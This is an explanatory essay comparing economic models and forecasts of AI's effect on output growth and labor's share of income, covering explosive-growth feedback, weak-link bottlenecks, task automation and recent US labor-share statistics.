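Compute-based simulations start with computing power instead of today's tasks. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do harder tasks, automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, built one such model, GATE. With its default settings, growth of world output reaches 30 percent a year by 2035.

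The same model, GATE, implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, close to a year's output of the United States. In GATE, a single planner who acts for everyone's benefit decides on investment, whereas real investors worry about losing their money. Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not personally expect average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues against high confidence that explosive growth is impossible and against treating it as almost certain.

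In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, AI takes on tasks in order of the computing power they require. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year if AI can do every task within 20 years, but continues much as usual if some tasks are too complex for AI ever to do. The result depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be, and the economic data behind the more cautious forecasts contain no evidence on that.

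### Long-run growth theory

Growth theorists start from the historical record. Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2026 scenarios, observes that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Jones's 2026 article *AI and Our Economic Future*, as summarized by Conversable Economist, explains this steady growth by weak links, tasks that are hard to automate and limit everything that depends on them. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free software could add only a limited amount to output.

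In Jones's illustrative calculation, replacing all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19 percent. The constant-elasticity formula gives the same figure if half of the inputs become unlimited, the other half stay fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.2. At 0.5, the value used in the 2026 scenarios, GDP would double. Economists have not measured how easily the rest of the economy could make use of unlimited thinking, and estimates from past technologies vary widely, so the 19 percent is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

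Jones and Christopher Tonetti used the same idea in a full growth model. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they found that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Other growth theorists disagree. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI and research, contrasts this model with one by Tom Davidson and colleagues, including Korinek, in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

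### Why the forecasts differ so much

Published estimates of AI's effect on annual growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth, percentage points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 | US TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.15 | US productivity and GDP |
| IMF | +0.2 | European productivity |
| OECD | +0.25 to +0.6 | US TFP |
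| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 to +1.3 | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 | US labor productivity |
| Korinek and Suh | growth of about 18 in total | Output, full automation in 20 years |
| GATE | growth of about 30 in total | World output by 2035 |

Over ten years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of annual growth makes an economy 0.7 percent larger than it would have been, and an extra 1.5 points makes it 16 percent larger. At 30 percent annual growth, an economy doubles in less than three years.

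The table overstates the disagreement a little, because the forecasts measure different things. A TFP gain leads firms to invest more, so labor productivity rises by about one and a half times as much, according to Aghion and Bunel. But the forecasts are not all independent of one another. The IMF, the European Central Bank and Penn Wharton all use Acemoglu's framework, so if his 23 percent is wrong, several of the low forecasts are wrong too. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published an estimate that AI would make GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, using a productivity assumption taken partly from Goldman Sachs.

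The forecasts differ more because of the economists' assumptions than because of their temperaments. Korinek has co-written the 18 percent forecast, the modest scenario of 2026 and an optimistic 2023 article predicting that output would nearly double in 20 years.

In AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Anton Shenk traces the spread in forecasts to disagreements that data could settle. One is whether AI will learn the hard tasks. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses and teachers keep their pay, Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks looks right, whereas a general narrowing of wage gaps would suggest that AI is advancing through both. Another concerns regulation, liability and habit, which explain much of the gap between the OECD and Goldman Sachs. A hospital may have an AI system that reads scans well and still not use it until insurers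 and courts decide who pays for a missed tumor, so AI adoption in health care would be more informative than adoption among software firms. Economists also disagree about whether AI can do research itself. Shenk proposes testing this by checking whether scientific output starts to rise with spending on computing instead of with the number of scientists.

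## Do current models leave out explosive growth?

Whether AI can do research matters so much because, in standard theory, replacing researchers with machines is one of two ways growth can speed up without limit. The other is replacing workers with machines in making goods, including more machines. Economists have published models of both, but the forecasts built on Acemoglu's framework contain neither. Epoch AI uses the term explosive growth for growth above 30 percent a year. This differs from growth whose rate keeps rising, since an economy could grow at a steady rate above 30 percent, or speed up for decades without reaching that level.

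### Machines that build machines

Doubling the machines in the 100-dollar economy raised output by only about a third, because the economy still needed workers. A machine that can do everything a worker does removes that limit. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with the simplest possible production function,

$$Y = mK + bL$$

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, b the output of a worker, and m the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If m is 0.5 and the economy invests 40 percent of its output, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year, before wear and tear, for as long as people keep investing. That is fast but steady growth. It becomes explosive if better technology also raises m, because the machines then multiply faster every year.

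People who expect to be much richer soon may save less, which would slow the acceleration. But Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future spending, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop it.

Land and other natural resources are a more serious obstacle, since machines can't build them. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, the population is constant, and machines earn a share α of all income. Because the stock of machines grows in step with output, output growth g satisfies g = 1 + αg, which gives g = 1/(1 − α) percent. When machines earn a third of income, growth is 1.5 percent. If machines can do all the work and earn 95 percent of income, with landowners receiving the rest, growth is 20 percent. Growth no longer explodes, but the difference would matter little to most people living through it. If the economy could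 not substitute anything for natural resources, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far away, because resources earn less than 5 percent of income and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight brings to the earth's surface.

They also argue that full automation will probably come even if AI progress is slow. If a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount of output, and ordinary growth keeps raising wages, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than the worker. New jobs would only postpone this, because people have a finite set of abilities, and a machine with all of them could do those jobs too. The argument assumes that such a robot is possible at some price, and it doesn't establish when this would happen.

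### When does research feed on itself?

The research route doesn't require machines to do any ordinary work. It depends on how fast new ideas arrive, which Korinek and colleagues describe with a standard equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \nu\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, the stock of ideas, which makes workers more productive. R is research input and ν is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster ideas come when more research goes on at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and β to 2.86, using a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others of how much research it took to sustain past growth.

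If research input rises by 1 percent and stays there, ideas at first arrive 1 percent faster. But each new idea makes the next one harder to find, so growth returns to its old rate once the stock of ideas is 1/2.86, or 0.35, percent above its previous path. A lasting increase in research therefore raises the level of ideas but does not permanently speed up their growth.

That changes if ideas themselves increase the amount of research. Suppose a 1 percent rise in ideas raises research input by x percent, so that R is proportional to A raised to the power x. Putting this into the equation gives

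$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda x - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up if the exponent is positive, which requires x to exceed β/λ (about 2.9). Each case in the table starts at 1 percent growth.

| Rise in research input for each 1% rise in ideas | Growth of ideas after the stock has doubled | After it has doubled again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.08% |
| 2.86% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
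| 4% | 2.2% | 4.9% |

As long as people do the research, x is roughly zero, because a good idea doesn't produce more researchers. Growth has stayed steady for over a century only because the number of researchers has increased enormously.

If machines do the research but making goods still requires workers, x rises to about 1, well short of the threshold. This is because 1 percent more ideas raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines. Trammell and Korinek round the 0.35 to a third and the threshold to 3, and find that automating research in this way would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

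Automating part of production as well makes the feedback stronger, because ideas raise output, output pays for more machines, and those machines raise output further. In the formula, x becomes 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to machines. At a share of 40 percent, x is 1.7, and it passes 3 only when more than two-thirds of all income goes to machines. So if the economy-wide estimate is right, growth explodes only after machines have taken over much of production.

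But the estimate varies greatly between fields, and a higher estimate means a lower threshold. Trammell and Korinek collect several.

| What the estimate covers | Rise in ideas from 1% more research | Threshold for x |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.35% | 2.9 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 0.6% | 1.7 |
| AI software | more than 1% | less than 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5% | 0.2 |

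The adjustment accounts for the fall in average ability as more people went into research, which would not happen if a laboratory could run many copies of its best AI model. The software estimate is based on the finding that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of researchers has grown more slowly. The figure for semiconductors is probably too high, because chipmakers must have benefited from ideas that other industries paid for.

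In AI software, x is about 1 even if nothing else changes, because an algorithm that needs 1 percent less computing lets the same chips run 1 percent more automated researchers. Since the threshold for AI software appears to be below 1, research on AI could speed up explosively while research in general could not. Software would still have to improve other things before output also grew explosively.

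### Feedback between fields

Each of these calculations treats a field on its own. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect the fields in a network, so that progress in one makes research in another more productive. In their model, growth explodes if technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The technological feedback runs between research fields, and the economic feedback arises because higher output pays for more research.

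Suppose that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes AI software 0.6 percent more efficient and chips 0.5 percent more efficient. Neither gain can sustain an acceleration alone, because each is less than 1 percent. But automated researchers consist of software running on chips, so the two gains together provide 1.1 percent more research effort, and the process accelerates. Using extra output to buy more chips adds to the total. When the total from AI is close to the 1 percent threshold, a small contribution from outside AI can take an economy over it.

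Davidson and colleagues then ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent of the work automated in other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where the equations give infinite output, within six years. No real economy can do this, so the result means growth would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped it. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

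The six-year figure depends on a very strong starting assumption, that AI does all of the research at AI laboratories. Davidson and colleagues note that laboratories increasingly use AI in their research, but their simulation doesn't forecast when AI will do all of it. The strength of the software feedback is also uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a non-technical piece based on mathematical work by two of the same economists, put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

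### Weak links and a slow explosion

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes both routes in a single model and finds a much slower acceleration. In the model, ideas improve workers a little and machines a lot, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so the tasks people still do hold back overall growth.

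They based the model on seven decades of US data. In every sector they studied, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. Automating a task therefore helped mainly because machines then improved at it faster than workers would have. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

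These estimates depend on knowing which tasks firms had automated in each year, and nobody recorded that. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and workers in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers.

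The model's simulations use two values for how fast machines improve. The table shows the baseline case, in which the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Rise in research input for each 1% rise in ideas (threshold: 3) | 2.85% | 6.2% |
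| Growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite income before 2060 |

The private-business case is only 5 percent short of the threshold, though people often quote it as evidence against explosive growth. Its growth rate eventually climbs toward 19 percent a year, but the next few decades are calm because the climb is slow, mainly due to weak links. In the computer-industry case, a simpler formula without weak links gives the time to the singularity as 1/((Φ − 1)g), where Φ, which is x divided by its threshold, is 2.06 and g, the initial growth rate, is 4.2 percent. That gives about 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full model.

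Long-run growth in the model also depends on whether people remain essential for any task. Jones and Tonetti tried versions in which machines eventually do everything and versions in which 3 percent of tasks always need a person. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, about 0.5 percent a year, even when machines improve as fast as in the computer industry. With the private-business values, the versions produce indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years, so growth could look normal for a lifetime whether or not an explosion was coming. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) concludes more generally that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

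The numbers are also still changing. The date after 2100 that Coey quoted comes from an earlier draft, and the version of March 29, 2026 warns that its figures may change. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post prompted by one of Jones's talks, quoted 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Its writer expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

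### What the weak-links model leaves out

Coey's main complaint is that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist could have written it ten years ago. His best example is that a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed rule. In a real economy, firms would direct their research at the weak links, where a better machine would earn the most. Weak links would then disappear faster than in the model, though some may be weak because they are hard to automate, not because nobody has tried.

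The model also leaves out the feedback in which better AI speeds up AI research in particular, because its single stock of ideas doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from ideas about anything else. Davidson and colleagues add this feedback.

Coey also doubts that the idea equation will stay the same. AI may make new ideas easier to find by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and it may help them make better use of a larger research effort. In the private-business case, a small change would be enough to cross the threshold. If 1 percent more research produced 0.36 percent more ideas instead of a third of a percent, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.03. But by the simple formula, growth starting at 2 percent would then take well over a thousand years to explode, so how far AI pushes the economy past the threshold matters much more than whether it crosses it.

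Two of Coey's suggestions are harder to assess. He would add digital workers, AI systems that accumulate through investment like machines but do the work of people. Machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would matter only if they improved or multiplied faster than other machines, as the computer-industry case partly assumes. He would also let machines make people better at the bottleneck tasks instead of only taking tasks over. Coey admits that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

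### Can a million researchers work at once?

The idea equation may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that doubling the research input always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however much research is already going on. In the Epoch AI essay *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. If a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity would still not double in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next one.

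Trammell's solution is to let progress depend on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up. Better simulators, faster chips and software for coordinating teams of AI agents let more researchers work at once. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold still applies. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

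Past data are little help in predicting which of these will happen, because the number of researchers has never exploded. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others have learned. But they also tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

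He thinks automated research will still probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasters who use past growth rates to predict that it will happen, and especially when. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast the tools for parallel work improve. As a test, he proposes that researchers give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

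Trammell and Korinek mention two other possible limits. AI models have learned from an enormous amount of text on the internet, but further progress may require new information about how people do their jobs, which accumulates only as fast as the economy operates. Competition could also slow research. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit until someone makes a better one. If inventions came ever faster, that period would shrink until the investment was no longer profitable.

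Even temporary growth in research could have permanent effects, though. By their estimate, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. A burst of research on that scale might eventually stall, but it could first produce the machines that automate the rest of production. Growth would then no longer depend on research alone.

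### Why GATE explodes so easily

GATE, Epoch AI's simulation, reaches explosive growth mainly by the production route, since its AI workers produce the output that pays for more of them. Epoch AI's *redux* essay describes its researchers' surprise at the results. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them.

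The paper calls the model's default path "far too aggressive to be plausible", since it has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. It therefore adds three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only a fraction of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers can't move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

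This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one optimistic setting. It is weaker evidence about the real economy, because the brakes don't explain the model's most visible error, its figure of $25 trillion for AI investment in 2025. Accounting for uncaptured profits and nervous investors reduces that from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far more than actual investment. Epoch AI sees this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, but concedes that investors may see something that GATE leaves out. GATE has no delay while firms adopt the technology, no separate treatment of robots, and no companies with market power.

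GATE also leaves out growth in total factor productivity and the possibility that AI software improves explosively while the rest of the economy carries on as before, both of which would speed up growth. So it covers the production route well but the research route poorly.

Much of the difference between GATE and the model of Jones and Tonetti comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. GATE's setting corresponds to about 0.6, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If AI becomes infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work and nothing else changes, output rises by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and by about 85 percent with 0.6. Korinek and colleagues report estimates both below and above one. If the elasticity is above one, weak links no longer cap output.

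### The assumption that rules it out in the 2026 scenarios

Korinek and colleagues state in their introduction that their model cannot produce a singularity or an explosive acceleration driven by research. The model does include the idea equation, and AI increases research in it. The government spends a set share of output on research, so the research budget rises when AI raises output.

Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent once and for all. The research budget also rises by 10 percent, which eventually raises the stock of ideas, and with it output, by about 3.5 percent. The next round adds 1.2 percent, and the total comes to roughly 15 percent. Each round is about a third of the one before because x is 1 and the threshold is 2.86. The rounds take decades. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

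In the model, a burst of research makes workers more productive but never improves AI or lets it do more tasks, because the inputs that describe AI all follow paths the economists chose in advance. Korinek and colleagues say that the gains from AI improving itself are in effect already included in the assumed savings. A user who expects such gains can enter a higher number but can't use the model to work out what that number should be.

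The assumption also makes one of the paper's findings less informative than it looks. Korinek and colleagues call it surprising that faster innovation adds so little growth even in the extreme scenario. But the effect is small in large part because the model leaves out the feedback from research to AI, so the small effect can't justify that omission. They acknowledge this when they describe their estimate as probably a lower bound.

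A separate assumption, that AI can take over only cognitive work, rules out explosive growth through production, because physical work then limits output however good AI becomes. The assumption is reasonable for a forecast that ends in 2030 but would be hard to defend for one that ends in 2045.

### Which kind of omission?

| Model | Machines that build machines | Research that improves AI |
|---|---|---|
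| Acemoglu, and forecasts that use his framework | Absent | Absent |
| Korinek and colleagues' 2026 scenarios | Switched off | Absent |
| GATE | Included | Mostly absent |
| Jones and Tonetti | Included | Included only as part of research in general |
| Davidson and colleagues | Included | Included |

Acemoglu's formula has no equation for investment or ideas, so no choice of inputs can make growth accelerate. In the 2026 scenarios, a user could raise the number that limits which tasks AI can do, but connecting research to AI's abilities would take a new equation. Jones and Tonetti leave out much less, and whether growth explodes in their model depends on how fast they assume machines will improve and whether some tasks will always need people.

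Explosive growth is another case where the institutions that use his framework had a model available and did not use it in their forecasts. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019, years before those forecasts appeared, that growth can explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Central banks were in a similar position before 2008 with models of the financial accelerator.

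Modelers before 2008 had less excuse for their omission than AI forecasters do, because economists could estimate the financial accelerator from past data. No past data can show how research behaves when machines do all of it, so a forecaster who adds the missing equation still has to guess its most important number. That uncertainty is a reason to publish results for several values, as Jones and Tonetti do, but it doesn't justify setting the number to zero without telling the reader. Korinek and colleagues do tell the reader, and two of them, Korinek and Charles Jones, have also helped write models in which growth explodes.

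## Do they leave out a collapse in labor's share of income?

If machines that can do people's jobs multiply fast enough to cause explosive growth, workers will normally receive a shrinking share of total income. Some models can't show this because their production function fixes labor's share, whatever the forecaster assumes about AI. In others, how far the share falls depends on the forecaster's inputs.

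### A share fixed in advance

A Cobb-Douglas function with fixed exponents keeps labor's share of income constant no matter how many machines the economy adds, so a forecaster who applies it to AI has assumed that the share will not change.

Assuming fixed exponents also lowers the forecast of output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises TFP in 2030 by 13.4 percent. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the same gain would raise output by 23 percent in a Cobb-Douglas economy. The task-based model gives 43 percent because each task that moves from workers to machines creates a use for more machines, an effect that fixed exponents leave out.

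Economists can keep the Cobb-Douglas form and still let labor's share of income fall. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gives 36 percent of income to capital and 64 percent to "task services", which people and automated systems supply together. Firms pay wages only for the human part. In his adverse scenario, AI mostly displaces less-skilled workers, and his parameter values imply that wages fall from 64 to about 55 percent of output. He chose the steepness of the curves that produce this result and describes the scenario as a stress test, not a central estimate.

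Fast growth does not strictly require a falling labor share either. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines build more machines without workers, but consumer goods need both, and each earns a fixed share of the income from those goods (Cobb-Douglas production). If the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year and machines earn 40 percent of that income, consumption grows by 8 percent a year and wages keep up with it. They set this case aside because it needs an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of exactly one in consumer goods.

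### The labor-share equation

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the change in labor's share is approximately

$$\Delta \ln s_L \approx -(1-\rho)\,\psi m d \;+\; (1-\sigma)\,\psi m d\,a \;-\; (1-\sigma)\,\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,\Delta \ln r$$

As before, m is the share of workers' tasks that AI affects, d is the share of those that people do with AI, and a is the cost saving. The fraction of its work that AI does without a person is ψ, and the number of new tasks for people per automated task is ρ. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, capital's share of income is s_K, and the rental rate that owners charge for the use of capital is r.

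In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30 percent of all work, and AI does nine-tenths of that work alone. In the 100-dollar economy, where workers earn $60, AI therefore takes over work that earned them $16.20. All of that money goes to the owners of the machines, even if a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. The economy creates no new tasks to make up for the loss.

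Workers then get back about $6.50, because some spending returns to the tasks they keep. The machines do their work for less than half of what it used to cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy more of this cheaper work but spend less on it in total, which leaves more to spend on everything else.

Scarce capital reduces that gain. Demand for machines suddenly far exceeds what investors have supplied, so the rental rate rises by about a sixth. Customers can't easily switch to other tasks, so they spend a larger share of their income on what machines produce, and workers lose another $3.40.

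| Effect on labor's share, in points of income | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks moved to machines, minus new tasks | -0.6 | -4.0 | -16.2 |
| Spending that returns to workers' tasks | +0.2 | +1.2 | +6.5 |
| Scarcer capital | -0.2 | -0.9 | -3.4 |
| Approximate total | -0.6 | -3.7 | -13.1 |
| Labor share in 2030, exact solution | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, labor's share falls almost as much in four years as the US labor share did in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, labor's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Owners of capital earn 81 percent more. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their total pay, and workers in other jobs gain nearly the same amount.

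### Which assumptions decide the result?

The table shows the extreme scenario with one assumption changed at a time. Korinek and colleagues report the results for the supply of capital. The other results come from their exact formula and assume, for simplicity, that displaced workers find new jobs at once. In the original scenario, this simplification changes the labor share by less than a percentage point.

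| Change to the extreme scenario | Labor share in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Capital grows by 1% for each 1% rise in the rental rate, instead of 3% | 41% |
| Unlimited capital at an unchanged return | 49% |
| Elasticity between tasks of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | about 45% |
| Elasticity between tasks of 1 | about 44% |
| One new task for every two automated | about 55% |
| One new task for every task automated | about 66% |

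The elasticity of substitution between tasks has little effect on labor's share over these few years. A lower elasticity returns more spending to workers' tasks, but it also means that scarce capital hurts workers more, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Labor's share falls even at an elasticity of one, because automation changes which tasks workers do. A Cobb-Douglas function with fixed exponents rules out that change.

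The supply of capital matters more for wages than for the labor share. The average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI if capital is slow to arrive, and 30 percent higher if its supply is unlimited. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, half of a very-long-run estimate that its authors called conservative because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. Korinek and colleagues also admit that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower value. They may be right that investors worldwide will finance computing equipment faster than they financed factories, but choosing 3 makes their scenarios better for workers than the historical evidence alone would.

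The number of new tasks determines whether labor's share collapses or rises. According to estimates by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, the economy created about as many new tasks as it automated between 1947 and 1987, and about half as many between 1987 and 2017. The extreme scenario assumes that it creates none, which is well below either rate. If the 1987–2017 rate continued, labor's share would fall by about 5 percentage points in that scenario instead of 15.

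But past rates may be a poor guide for AI. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine basic mental functions people already use. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, defines a goal, drafts a text, reads the result and decides whether to try again. Past machines could do few of these things, so new jobs went to people. If AI can do all of them, it can do new jobs as soon as they appear.

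The elasticity of 0.5 has the same weakness, because it traces back to a 2019 study of three broad groups of occupations.

### When does the share go to zero?

The simplest case of AI that can do any job is Trammell and Korinek's economy in which machines substitute perfectly for workers. Suppose machines produce $40 of output and workers $60. If the number of machines rises tenfold, workers still earn $60 because they produce as much as before, but their share of income falls from 60 percent to 13 percent. After a hundredfold rise, it is 1.5 percent.

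Wages can fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use. In a version with two sectors, robots work alone in one and people work with equipment in the other. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the second sector, leaving its workers with less equipment. If 40 percent of that sector's income goes to equipment, wages rise only when workers' own productivity grows more than two-thirds as fast as robots improve.

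Korinek and Suh describe the process as a race between automation and investment. The table uses their production function, with an elasticity of 0.5, for a made-up economy in which a machine and a worker are equally good at any task both can do.

| Machines per worker | Tasks that need a person | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 3 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
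| 19 | 10% | 19 | 3.6 | 19% |
| 19 | None | 20 | 1.0 | 5% |

At the start, workers are a quarter of the combined workforce of people and machines, but 40 percent of tasks require people, so their labor is scarce. When only 10 percent of tasks require people, most workers must compete with machines, and wages fall by half even though output rises. More investment makes workers scarce again and raises wages above the starting level, while labor's share keeps falling. Once machines can do every task, people earn only what a machine earns.

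In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, whether that takes 5 years or 20. They show that no pattern of saving can prevent this. Wages can rise forever only if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. In another simulation, AI automates many jobs quickly and then stalls. Wages collapse at first but recover after investment catches up.

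Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar end point for labor's share but is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the work people do, exists and that computing power grows without limit. The economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or running logistics. People may keep other work, such as hospitality, but firms would automate that too if workers became expensive. A worker therefore never earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labor's share falls to zero as computing power grows.

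Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. A small group of workers could always leave and rebuild the old economy among themselves, so the new economy must pay them at least as much as they would earn there. He accepts that the argument fails if the group also needs land or energy for which the AGI economy would outbid it. The old economy in his argument uses no computing power, so its wages would be lower than today's, and the result does not rule out a fall from current levels.

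His figures also suggest that the end point may be distant. He cites a range for the human brain that includes the equivalent of 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At that rate, the world's 8 billion people together do about 80,000 times as many calculations as all the world's computers, by his estimate, which dates from 2023. Labor's share can stay high under his formula until computing power closes most of that gap. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, and note that his striking predictions also depend on abundant computing power.

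Before full automation, labor's share can fall while pay rises. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, in a competitive economy, the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. If labor's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the average wage. The paper estimates that the share is above that level today, but warns that wages in some sectors could fall and inequality could rise.

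### Could weak links protect labor's share?

The weak links that slow growth can also raise labor's share. In the earlier example, 10 percent of tasks need a person. If that never changes, labor's share is 19 percent with 19 machines per worker, 55 percent with 99, and more than 90 percent with 999. Machine work becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the few tasks only people can do.

This is a counterexample, but it requires some tasks that machines can never do, and labor's share falls a long way before it recovers. If machines later learned to do those tasks, the share would drop to almost nothing.

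People might choose to reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for humans. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic" and find that wages can keep growing if there are enough of them. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, although engines took over most of their work long ago. But they conclude that economic theory can't predict what people will pay for human services when machines could do the work instead.

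### What the statistics show

The US labor share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates by dividing pay by output, is already at a record low. The latest published level is 52.8 percent, for the second quarter of 2026 (BLS, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), compared with an average of 62.4 percent in the 1980s (Scheid 2026). The business sector's labor share fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, according to *Business Sector* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

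The Commerce Department's measure is lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits took a record share.

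The measures differ because statisticians make different choices about what counts as labor and what counts as income. Suppose an economy has an income of $100. Employees receive $50, self-employed people receive $8, rent on housing is $10, and $16 only replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Employees' pay is 50 percent of income. If a statistician counts $5 of the self-employed income as pay for work, labor's share is 55 percent. Leaving housing rent out of income raises the share to 61 percent, and leaving out the $16 as well raises it to 74 percent.

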